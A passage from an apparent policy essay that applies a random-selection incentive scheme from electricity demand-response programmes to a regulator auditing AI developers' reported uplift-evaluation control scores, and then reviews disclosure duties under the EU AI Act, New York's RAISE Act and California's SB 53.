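Suppose a unit of electricity costs 20p, the reward is 30p, the penalty is 20p, and each customer has a 20% chance of being picked. A customer that would normally use 10 units reports 11. If the company picks it, the customer earns 30p for a cut it never made. Otherwise it must either pay the 20p penalty or spend 20p on a unit it doesn't need. On average, the false report changes its income by

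0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10p

Reporting 9 units doesn't help either. The customer would lose 30p if picked and gain nothing otherwise, an average loss of 6p, so it does best to tell the truth.

The random choice is essential because, at these prices, a customer profits from exaggerating if its chance of being picked is above 40%. In general, that chance must be no higher than e/(r + e), where e is the price of electricity and r is the reward. The penalty must be at least e, and the reward must be high enough to persuade every picked customer to cut as much as it can. A customer that knew it would always be picked would earn 30p for every false unit. The Maine mills were almost in that position, because the grid operator accepted their offers on most days.

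Under this rule, a programme that picks only 20% of its customers must recruit five times as many as it needs. The rule also assumes that customers know how much they will use. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) allows for uncertain use and penalises deviations in both directions, but this version limits exaggeration without eliminating it. The evidence for both versions is mathematical. A customer that could predict when it would be picked could still exaggerate on those days.

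A safety regulator might try to copy the idea. Each developer would report its control score, the regulator would rerun a random selection of control arms, and a developer would pay a fine for each point of difference between its reported score and the regulator's. This has three problems.

Like pre-registration, the reruns would show whether a developer had reported its control accurately, but not whether the control was fair. The electricity rule avoids this problem because the right baseline is the customer's ordinary use, which the meter records whenever the customer isn't picked. Uplift evaluations can't do the same, because nobody can observe what an attacker would have done without a particular model.

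The regulator would also regularly fine honest developers because of chance differences in scores. If the developer and the regulator each tested 50 people with a true success rate of 40%, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 10 points.

Finally, a small change in a score can be worth a lot of money to a developer if it crosses a safety threshold. If staying below the threshold saves the developer £20 million and the regulator reruns one trial in ten, the fine for a false score would have to exceed £200 million to deter cheating, even if reruns always caught it. Random reruns could still be useful without fines, because a developer that expects one has a reason to describe its control accurately.

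### What the law requires companies to disclose

A law could impose any of these rules, or at least make companies say which control they used. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Stelling and colleagues write that developers can show compliance with the EU act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

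Neither paper describes a duty to disclose what a control arm could use, how long it had or what it scored. Both summarise the laws only briefly, so the laws or their guidance may contain more detailed requirements. But a general duty to report evaluations would probably allow a description of the control arm as vague as "internet access".

SB 53 might indirectly hold developers to the controls they promise. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer's framework promised to test every new model against both web search and the best public model, dropping the comparison with the public model might lead to a fine. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less, and the fine may be small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.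 A direct legal duty to publish the control arm's tools, time, pay and score would apply to every developer, however vague its framework.
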